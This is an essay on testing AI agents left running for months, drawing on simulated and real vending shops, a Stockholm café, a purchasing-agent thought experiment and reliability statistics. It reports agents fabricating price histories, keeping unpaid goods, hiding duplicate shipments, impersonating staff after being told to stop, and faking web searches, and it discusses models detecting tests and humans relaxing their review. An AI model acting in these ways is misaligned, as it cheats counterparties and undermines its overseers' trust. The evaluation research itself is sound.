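# Long-run AI deployment states that depend on real time and the outside world

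## Accumulated states and the shortcuts tests take to reach them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It might send an email, place an order, read the reply and act on it. Companies have begun to leave agents running for weeks or months. Unlike a fresh copy of the same system, an agent that has run that long has notes from earlier weeks and outstanding orders, and the people who deal with it have learned what they can get from it. Testers want to know how an agent behaves under these conditions before anyone relies on it. Few can wait months for each result, so they create the conditions artificially, with invented records, simulated customers and a clock that skips ahead. This method works for some long-run conditions and fails for others, and it is easy to misjudge which are which.

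One company ran a small shop first in simulation and then in an office lunchroom, which shows both the strength and the weakness of the method.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run and observes them, published its simulation in February 2025. In *Vending-Bench*, its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), gave an agent $500 and a vending machine, and charged it $2 a day. The agent looked up products on a search engine, ordered them from wholesalers by email and set the prices, while a second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine. The emails never reached real wholesalers; GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the replies using real data about each supplier. Customers could only buy or not buy, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the price, weekday, month and weather, plus random noise.

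Each tool use moved the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay its fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten real hours. The longest covered 222 simulated days.

The best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a final net worth (cash plus unsold stock) of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Claude's worst run, the agent tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived, took the error to mean the business had failed, and wrote to the FBI about the $2 fee.

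The real shop opened soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, also played the wholesaler, so the shop was partly staged. But the customers were real Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on Slack, a workplace chat service.

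One customer asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which led to a run of orders for metal objects. The agent sold many of these below cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. Other customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop lost money. On the night of 31 March, the agent began to write as though it were human, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

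Lukas Petersson, one of the two founders, told PYMNTS in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the biggest reason the agent did so much worse with real customers was the customers themselves, whose conversations with it "created all of these strange scenarios". Anthropic put more of the blame on the agent, citing its limited tools, its weak memory, and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which had probably left it too willing to grant requests. These explanations are broadly compatible, since that willingness did no harm in Vending-Bench, where customers had no way to make requests.

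The office shop's results are harder to blame on a worse model, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had topped the simulation. Simulated runs had already produced the letters to the FBI before the blue blazer incident at Anthropic, so this sort of odd collapse can happen without real people. Anthropic never found out what triggered its own case.

By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), a customer database, a record of what each item had cost, a web browser, and a second agent acting as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was instructing the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The benefit of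 the chief-executive agent was less clear. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and Anthropic suspected that the profits came in spite of it.

The customers had changed too. Anthropic's staff "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals" (Claudius was the agent's nickname), although many had moved on to other tricks, such as proposing a fixed-price onion contract of a kind that US law forbids. When the tricks slowed down, Anthropic handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who soon found ways to get things for free. The model, tools, instructions and customers all changed within the same few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. The reporters' success suggests that the office had become calmer partly because its customers had changed.

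Anthropic's office was also an unusual setting for a shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users, over $14,000 in sales and no meaningful profit. At each site, customers usually tried to fool the agent several times a day, and one bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing but conceded that it might make the deployments less realistic, which seems right because few vending machines serve people whose job is to find flaws in AI systems.

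The current version of the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, it adds dishonest suppliers, deliveries that come late or never, and customers who demand refunds. In the results that accompany Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. These sums aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the rules and scoring changed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

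The real vending machine has improved as well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, who found the machine "a bit boring" after six months because it ran so smoothly, and by June 2026 doubted that humans could do much better. Harder businesses have done worse. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, and by the time of the visit described in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the café's 300,000 kronor had shrunk to 18,486 in under three months. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café was still making no profit in November. It logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

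Lukas Petersson's explanation is that the agent does better with simpler operations, and a café involves contractors, baristas and city regulators. That is plausible, but the café also changed models partway through, from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There is also no human-run café at the same address to compare it with, so it would be hard to tell from the accounts whether poor results came from the manager or the location.

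### What builds up during a long run

In all these shops, the agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, receives the result as text, and uses that text to choose the next call. The model normally stays the same throughout, while the text it receives and the world it acts on change.

A model's context is the text it can take in at one step, and its length is limited to a certain number of tokens (short pieces of words). Backlund and Petersson's agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their own history. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that the agent running the Stockholm café bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson, who works for Andon Labs, suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the context, so the agent ordered again with no record of them.

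To make up for this, developers give agents memory files, which are notes the agent saves outside its context and can read later. A memory file may be a plain page of text or a searchable database, and it affects behaviour only if the agent opens it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a summary of every simulated day in Vending-Bench but never looked one up. At Andon Labs's shop in San Francisco, the agent Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written.

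An *accumulated state* is everything that differs, inside and outside the system, because the system has already been running for some time. The inside part includes context and memory files. For a shop agent, the outside part includes the stock, the bank balance, the unpaid invoices, and the customers who have learned that pleading works. It can also include the opinions of people the agent will never hear from again. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, the AI running the café, wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, and did so again under a colleague's name after being told to stop. Whatever the officials now think of the café is part of its accumulated state, but testers can't learn it from the system's files.

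A *synthetic state* is an accumulated state that testers wrote or simulated, not one produced by a real deployment. The year in Vending-Bench 2 is synthetic because it involves no real suppliers or customers, even though the agent writes its own notes and makes its own mistakes.

### Four shortcuts and their uses

Testers have four main ways to produce a synthetic state, and they often combine them.

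With a *prefilled history*, the tester writes the earlier part of the record, including the messages, tool calls and their results, and puts it into the agent's context. The model then continues as if all of that had happened. To see how a shop agent handles its fortieth request for a discount, a tester can write the first thirty-nine in an afternoon, or have a model write them. The main advantage is precision, because the tester can rerun the same moment a hundred times and change one sentence of the history each time.

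Testers can do the same for memory files with *invented memories*. They plant a note, such as a staff policy from last month or a remark that a certain customer always pays, and watch whether the agent looks it up, follows it or checks it against anything else. This could catch lapses like Luna's with little effort.

*Simulated users* are models or formulas that stand in for people. Vending-Bench used a model for the suppliers and a formula for the shoppers. Testers can make simulated users as numerous and hostile as they like, and run them at any hour, without harming real people.

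Last, a *simulated clock* is software that gives the agent a date and moves that date forward in jumps, so deliveries that would take days arrive after a few more lines of text.

Simulated businesses of this sort have become common. *AutoVend* (2026), a test of agents that run vending machines, lists others built around online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket.

Simulation is faster and cheaper than a real deployment. The Stockholm café used up 281,514 kronor to produce a single history less than three months long, while the expense of a simulated year is computing time. Simulation is also safer. In the September 2026 runs, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use on its suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Every supplier they cheated was software, so the runs exposed this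 behavior without harming real businesses.

Repeatability is probably the strongest reason to use a simulation. Backlund and Petersson reran GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, changing nothing else, and the agents with more context did worse. They also compared the day each model's context filled up with the day its sales stopped and found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.167), so a full context could not fully explain the breakdowns. No one can rerun Anthropic's shop from March 2025 with a larger context and the same employees behaving the same way.

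Repeated runs also show how much luck affects the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs averaged more than twice the human's result, but one of them sold nothing. Results still vary a good deal between runs. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives Claude Opus 5 an average of $11,182, plus or minus about $2,100. A real shop provides only one run, so we can't tell from the month in Anthropic's office alone whether it was typical for that agent or unusually bad.

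The simulation was also good at finding faults in the agent. Most of the failed runs in 2025 began when the agent made the same small mistake of acting as though goods had arrived on the morning of the expected date, when they might come later that day. A developer can fix this before the agent handles real stock.

### What the shortcuts may miss

Anthropic concluded that simulated tests "only get you so far". What they miss lies mostly outside the agent. One gap is elapsed time, the real calendar time since a deployment began (also called wall-clock time). A simulated clock changes the date the agent reads, but no real time passes for anyone else. Real users change over the weeks, as Anthropic's staff did when they got bored with haggling. Outside events happen that no tester thought to include, such as a new tax or a supplier's bankruptcy. Other companies' agents may adjust their behaviour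 in response. The world also responds to the system's own actions. For example, a customer who gets a free tungsten cube will probably come back for another, and may bring a colleague.

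## Sorting conditions by whether they can be made in advance

Suppose a wholesaler of catering supplies uses an AI agent to buy its stock. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum for similar work, negotiating small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). The wholesaler's agent starts on 1 January. It emails about 40 suppliers for quotes, haggles and places orders, and one of two employees must approve any order over €5,000.

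By the end of June, the agent has exchanged 6,000 messages and saved 90 notes in its memory file. The two employees, who used to read every order, now approve each one within seconds. Some suppliers have noticed that the agent always accepts their second offer and have begun to raise it. In May, a new tariff made imported paper cups more expensive.

The wholesaler would have liked to know in December how the agent would behave in June. A tester could have written most of the messages in advance, but could not have produced a supplier who had already haggled with this agent for five months.

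### Four questions about a condition

The first step in sorting a long-run condition is to identify where it exists. The old messages and the memory file are text that the agent reads, so a tester can create the same condition by writing the same text. The suppliers' knowledge of the agent's habits is in the minds of sales staff or in their pricing software, and the agent sees only the resulting emails.

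The next question is whether the system's actions affect the condition. The tariff would have arrived whatever the agent bought, but the suppliers raised their second offers because the agent kept accepting them. The answer can depend on scale. One wholesaler's orders don't move the world price of sunflower oil, but the orders of a company as large as Walmart might, and so might those of a single agent that thousands of wholesalers use.

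The third question is whether the condition needs elapsed time to form. The 6,000 messages took six months to pile up, but a program could have written the same text overnight. The employees' habit of approving without looking, however, grew out of months of orders that turned out fine. A rough test is to imagine setting every computer's clock forward to June. Quotes would expire and invoices would fall due, but the employees would be as alert as on the first day.

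Finally, conditions differ in whether the system can check them against outside sources. If a tester plants a note about a 12% tariff on paper cups, the agent may look at the customs website, find no such tariff, and have reason to distrust the note or conclude that it is in a test. So a tester who invents a checkable condition also has to build whatever the agent might consult. Models are already good at spotting tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified about 99% or more of the transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on crude cues such as exam-style questions. A condition that the agent can't check is easier to fake because nothing will contradict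 it, but in real use the agent can't find out when it is wrong about such a condition.

### Which parts of the world a recording can replace

These questions become more precise if we split the state at each step *t* into three parts.

Rₜ is the system's own record, which consists of its context, its memory files, and the ledger of stock, orders and cash. The stock is outside the agent, but a tester can write a program to calculate it from orders, deliveries and sales, so it is convenient to include it in Rₜ.

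Iₜ is the independent stream, meaning outside events that unfold the same way whatever the system does, such as the weather or a tariff.

Wₜ is the responsive world, meaning the people, agents and institutions whose behaviour changes because of what the system does.

At each step the agent takes an action Aₜ, and the two outside parts move on with these probabilities:

P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ)

P(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Iₜ, Aₜ)

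The record then grows by the action and by whatever text comes back.

The action Aₜ appears only in the line for the responsive world. The probability of a six-month stream of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Where the action is absent, this product doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a recording of last year's tariffs and weather is just as valid for a new agent as for the one that was running at the time. In the responsive world, every factor includes an action. A recording of suppliers' emails is a sample of how they respond to the buyer who was haggling with them. If a different buyer makes a different bid in week two, the recorded reply from week three responds to a bid that the new buyer never made.

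*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this split for problems such as assigning customers' computing jobs to machines in a data centre. It shows that a developer can replay recorded requests to evaluate any decision rule, including one that wasn't running when the recording was made. The developer must also know how everything else in the system changes, which in a data centre is largely bookkeeping. No one has an equivalent rule for how a supplier's opinion of a buyer will change. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the replay of conditions the agent doesn't affect to language-model agents, using weeks of news and market prices. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers conditions that do respond, in the case of predictions that people react to, such as traffic forecasts.

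Amazon has applied this split to real purchasing. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) replay recorded demand, prices, costs and delivery times, and calculate stock and incoming goods from the orders that a new purchasing policy would place. In two deployments, covering about 20,000 and 100,000 products, the simulator came within 12 to 13% of the real weekly volume of incoming goods. For individual products, it predicted orders less accurately than stock. Real orders were about 0.7 times as large as the simulated ones, perhaps because the simulator left out real constraints that reduced them.

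One of the deployments ran for a year and assigned products to the new policy at random, so Wang and colleagues could check whether the supposedly independent events really were independent. Prices and costs passed the check, but demand and delivery times differed slightly but detectably between products under the new policy and the rest. The check did not identify a cause, though a supplier that receives bigger orders may, for example, take longer to fill them. Independence is therefore an approximation even at a company with excellent data, and finding out how good it is takes a real randomised deployment.

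In other settings the error is large enough to reverse the result. Video streaming services use an algorithm to pick the picture quality of each few seconds of video, and engineers often compare algorithms by replaying logged download speeds. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) tuned one such algorithm and compared it with an established rival. Replay predicted that the new version would stall 1.34 times as much as the rival, but with real viewers it stalled 0.7 times as much. The logged speeds depended partly on the old algorithm's choices, because a small download often ends before the connection reaches full speed. The researchers got better predictions by estimating the connection's underlying capacity, which the algorithm doesn't affect, from data in which viewers were assigned algorithms at random.

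The wholesaler's testers must also choose what to replay. They can safely replay last year's tariff schedule and world oil prices. Last year's quotes are riskier to replay, even though they also look like market data, because suppliers wrote them for a human buyer who haggled in a particular way.

### The purchasing agent after six months

The table sorts eight conditions the agent might face at the end of June. "By a known rule" means the condition changes with the agent's actions, but in a way testers can program.

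| Condition | Where it sits | Does it respond to the agent? | Does it need elapsed time? | Can the agent check it? | Can testers make it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 past messages | Text the agent reads | By a known rule | No | Yes, against order records | Yes |
| Memory file with old prices | Text the agent reads | By a known rule | No | Yes, by asking for a quote | Yes, if they also supply current prices |
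| Stock and unfilled orders | The company's ledger | By a known rule | No | Yes | Yes, by calculation |
| New tariff on paper cups | Government | No | No | Yes, on the customs website | Yes, if someone thinks of it |
| Summer rise in demand | The wholesaler's customers | Barely | No | Yes, in sales figures | Yes, by replaying past summers |
| Employees who have stopped checking | Two people's habits | Yes | Yes | Partly, from approval times | No, only the quick approvals |
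| Suppliers who have learned its bidding | Sales staff and pricing software | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No, only guesses at their emails |
| A supplier who has given up on the wholesaler | One person's opinion | Yes | Yes | No, silence has many causes | No, only the silence |

Tests of the first two rows already exist. *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, makes comparisons fair by giving every agent the same prepared history of conversations and then setting tasks that depend on it. However, its simulated apps don't have outages, other users never change anything during a task, and no new conversations arrive while the test runs. For the memory file, *Momento* (2026) is closer to what the wholesaler needs. It tests service agents over several sessions, and they failed most often because they assumed that what they knew from earlier sessions was still true instead of checking it again.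 An agent with that weakness would keep ordering paper cups at April's price, and the wholesaler might not find out until December.

For the conditions below the row on summer demand, the testers can write only the traces that a condition leaves in text. They can make every approval come back within seconds, but they can't find out whether these two employees would ever approve that quickly. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that reviewers relax over time, but it is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down over the same months, so reviewers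 had not simply become more lenient with all code. But the coding agents received updates during the study, and if their code got better, the reviewers may have been right to relax.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced one kind of supervision with another. The wholesaler's employees might do the same, for instance by skipping routine orders and reading unusual ones closely, so a tester who writes them as either always attentive or never attentive is guessing.

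### How often a state arises, and what the system does in it

Let *s* stand for one complete state: the record, the stream and the responsive world at some moment. Every moment of real use falls into exactly one state, so we can get the overall chance of a harmful act by taking each state in turn and adding up:

P(harmful act) = Σₛ P(s) × P(harmful act | s)

P(s) is the *arrival rate*, meaning how often the state comes about in real use. P(harmful act | s) is the *conditional behaviour*, meaning how likely the system is to act harmfully once it is in that state. Repeated runs from a synthetic state measure the conditional behaviour but not the arrival rate, because the tester put the system in that state by hand.

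Suppose a test finds one harmful act in 1,000 trials of some state, and a million people use the system. For simplicity, assume each user who reaches the state gives the system one chance to act. With the same test result, we should expect one harmful act if the state arises for 0.1% of users (1,000 people) and 100 if it arises for 10% (100,000 people).

One event in 1,000 trials also gives an imprecise estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The tester can narrow that range by running more trials, but more trials won't help with the arrival rate.

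The wholesaler can do the same calculation for its suppliers. Suppose the testers write emails from suppliers who raise their second offer, and the agent accepts an inflated price 20% of the time. Each of the 40 suppliers sends one quote a week. If two of them have worked out the agent's habit, the wholesaler overpays about once every two and a half weeks. If 30 have, it overpays about six times a week. The 20% figure is useful and a good reason to fix the agent before January, but the wholesaler can't use it to predict how many suppliers will have worked out the habit by June.

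OpenAI has measured the two factors separately for one kind of state. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from real traffic that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. To study behaviour, OpenAI ran more than 1,000 difficult test conversations related to mental health, and scored its new model's replies as 92% compliant with its guidelines, against 27% for the previous version. Multiplying the 0.07% by the 8% of replies that fell short would not give a valid weekly failure rate, because the two factors have to describe the same state. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

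The arrival rate is also the harder factor to measure. These conversations are so rare that any detector sensitive enough to catch most of them will also raise false alarms, and OpenAI expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

If testers simulate a population of users and count how often each state comes up, they get arrival rates for simulated users, which can differ from the rates for real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same customer-service-style tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. For coding and writing tasks, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between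 24 simulators and real users, including behaviours the simulators invented. States that come from frustrated or devious people, such as the hagglers at Anthropic's office shop, would be too rare in such a simulation.

The arrival rate also depends on the system. Fewer suppliers would exploit an agent that haggled less predictably, so the rate the wholesaler measures for this year's agent may not hold for next year's.

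### Isn't it all just text?

A serious objection to this sorting is that the model itself normally stays the same during a run, so whatever has built up in the outside world can affect its behaviour only through the text that reaches it. For example, if suppliers have learned how the model bids, this reaches it only as a series of emails with rather high second offers. On this view, every condition in the table belongs in the same class as the message history, and a good enough writer could produce them all.

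If a tester had the exact text that the agent would read on 30 June, including every result its tools would return, running the model on that text would show how it behaves without a six-month wait. Testers can get close to this in some settings. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate tool results for a coding agent that OpenAI's employees use, and a third to judge which sessions were real. With no extra help for the imitator, the judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

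The text an agent sees determines what it does, but not always what happens afterwards. In both January and June, the agent's request for 3,000 boxes of gloves gets the same reply, "Approved". Only in January has an employee read the order, and that employee would have caught an extra zero. The model behaves the same way in both months, but the wholesaler is much less safe in June.

Even to test only the agent's own behaviour, someone has to choose which texts to run. A context of 30,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10 to the power of 150,000 different texts. Almost all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, and nobody can tell from the model which will turn up or how often. In a long deployment, later texts also depend on earlier ones. What a supplier writes in June depends on the agent's bids in March, so to write June's emails correctly, a tester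 would need to know how that supplier learns.

The best way around this so far is to reuse text from past deployments. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They sampled the conversations at random from ordinary traffic, so the sample also reflected how often each situation occurs. Across three releases, some type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a set of prompts chosen to be difficult predicted it in seven.

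The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This supports the objection, at least for chat, where people's conversations with one model resemble those they have with its successor.

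When the same researchers replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error in their forecasts grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They describe their forecasts as estimates for the traffic they sampled, and warn that a new use or tool could change that traffic. They also replaced only one reply per conversation, so the method can't show how users would have adapted to the new model over time. Samples can also miss rare states. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

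The wholesaler is worse off than OpenAI because in December it has no traffic from an earlier agent to sample. It does have years of emails between its suppliers and its last human buyer, which would provide a decent stock of realistic messages for testing how the agent handles a late delivery or a confusing quote. But the emails can't show how many of the 40 suppliers will work out by June that the agent always takes the second offer, because the human buyer may never have done so.

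## Working out how much real running time is needed

The wholesaler's testers can't write some conditions in advance, such as suppliers who have learned the agent's habits. To see these conditions, the testers have to let the agent buy from real suppliers and wait. They must decide how many copies to run and for how long. Surgeons, aircraft engineers, manufacturers and drug regulators have all had to work out how much a record without failures proves, and most of their answers also apply to agents.

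### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This gets smaller as *p* gets larger, so we can ask how large *p* could be before a clean record would be a real surprise. The usual threshold for a surprise is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 95% confidence, 100 clean runs put the failure chance at no more than about 3%, and 1,000 put it at no more than about 0.3%. The 95% means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20. The true value may be far below the limit, or even zero. Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended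 it, for series of more than 30 cases, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

The rule assumes that the runs resemble real use and that someone notices each failure. An agent paying 4% too much for napkins is harder to notice than a patient's death.

The rule of three also assumes that runs fail independently, which is a bigger problem for agents. Suppose that on one day in 100 something happens that makes every copy of the agent fail, such as an outage at the bank. If the testers run 10,000 copies on the same day, there is a 99% chance that they all succeed. The rule then puts the failure chance at no more than 0.03%, when it is really 1%, because the runs covered only one day. Copies of one model also share the same faults. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and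 Zhao, 2022) shows how testers can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a cautious limit on the failure chance. Spreading the runs over many days would be simpler and probably better.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, and the tester had no earlier view of its reliability, the chance that it lasts a further time *t* is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 90 clean days, an agent therefore has an even chance of lasting another 90. If the wholesaler wants to be 95% sure of no failure, it can look less than five days ahead.

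### Failure rates too low to show by testing

For critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years from a single system.

Testing can't show that a system meets a very strict reliability requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years.

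Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around this, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They conclude that anyone who is very confident in such a system before it goes into use must base most of that confidence on something other than testing.

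A purchasing agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Suppose the wholesaler would accept one serious mistake every ten years of running. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this standard takes 30 years of running without a serious mistake, which 120 copies can accumulate in three months.

This calculation treats 120 copies for three months as equal to one copy for 30 years, which is correct only if the risk of failure stays the same as the agent gets older. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the risk changes, testers would have to put the system into a random state from each point in its working life and test it there. In the wholesaler's case, a random state from day 180 includes suppliers who have dealt with the agent for 180 days, and the testers have no such suppliers.

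### Many short runs or a few long ones

The *age* of a deployment is how long it has been running. *Exposure* is the running time of all deployments added together. Running more copies at once adds exposure faster, but it doesn't make any copy age faster.

The *hazard* is the chance of failure in the next short interval, given no failure so far. Adding up the hazard from the start to age *t* gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). The chance that a run reaches age *t* without a failure is e^(−H(t)), so the chance that *n* independent runs all do so is e^(−nH(t)). Setting this to 0.05 gives the rule of three again, in the form H(t) ≈ 3/n.

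Suppose the testers run 10,000 copies of the agent for one day each and none fails. The cumulative hazard at day 1 is then at most 0.0003. The wholesaler wants to know the cumulative hazard at day 90, which depends on how the hazard changes with age.

If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard at day 90 is at most 90 × 0.0003 = 0.027, so the chance of a failure by then is no more than 2.7%. The testers would have got the same limit from 111 runs of 90 days without a failure, since 3/111 is also 0.027.

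If one more supplier works out the agent's habits every week, and each adds the same risk, the hazard grows in proportion to age and the cumulative hazard grows with the square of age. At day 90 the cumulative hazard could be as high as 8,100 × 0.0003 = 2.43, which means a failure chance of up to 91%. The wholesaler can therefore learn almost nothing about day 90 from the 10,000 clean runs.

The failure may also be impossible in the early weeks. If suppliers review a new customer's prices only after two months, the review cannot cause a failure before day 60, and no number of one-day runs would reveal the problem.

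The table gives the highest chance of failure by day 90 that is consistent with having seen no failures. Every row uses about 10,000 days of exposure.

| Clean runs | Time the testers wait | Constant hazard | Hazard grows in proportion to age | No failure possible before day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 1 day | 1 day | 2.7% | 91% | No limit |
| 1,000 of 10 days | 10 days | 2.7% | 22% | No limit |
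| 333 of 30 days | 30 days | 2.7% | 8% | No limit |
| 111 of 90 days | 90 days | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Longer runs help a lot even if they end before day 90. Going from one-day to 30-day runs, without adding exposure, cuts the limit in the fourth column from 91% to 8%. But testers can't tell from one-day runs which column applies, because those runs all end on day 1. They can find out only by running deployments for longer, or by understanding the cause of a failure well enough to say how it develops.

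The hazard can also fall with age. An agent that makes its worst mistakes in the first week, before anyone has corrected its instructions, will look worse in short runs than in long ones.

### Steps and days

Good evidence shows that agents get worse as a task goes on, but in the best-studied cases the cause is the number of steps, which testers can run through quickly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models in 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks with up to 32 steps. In one task, the agent followed a chain of links and had to inspect each link to see the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but with 16 links, none succeeded more than a third of the time. In the longer runs across the study, the accuracy of individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third.

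These were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current agents keep a simulated shop running for a year. The results are therefore weak evidence of when today's agents would fail. The fall in accuracy also may not mean that each new step gets harder. Agents rarely recovered from a first error, so the later steps include more runs that had already gone wrong.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text the model had to read. With the same number of steps but a shortened history, performance fell faster, which suggests that long text was not the main cause of the decline. But in Vending-Bench, agents with a longer context did worse. The two tests differ in many ways, but researchers can investigate the disagreement within days because neither depends on elapsed time.

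The wholesaler's testers can use the same method. If the model takes a minute for each of the agent's 6,000 messages, a test can cover all six months in about four days.

Butler and Finelli noticed this advantage in systems that receive inputs slowly. For their one-in-a-billion requirement, they assumed each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years of testing, but one that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check that each answer is right.

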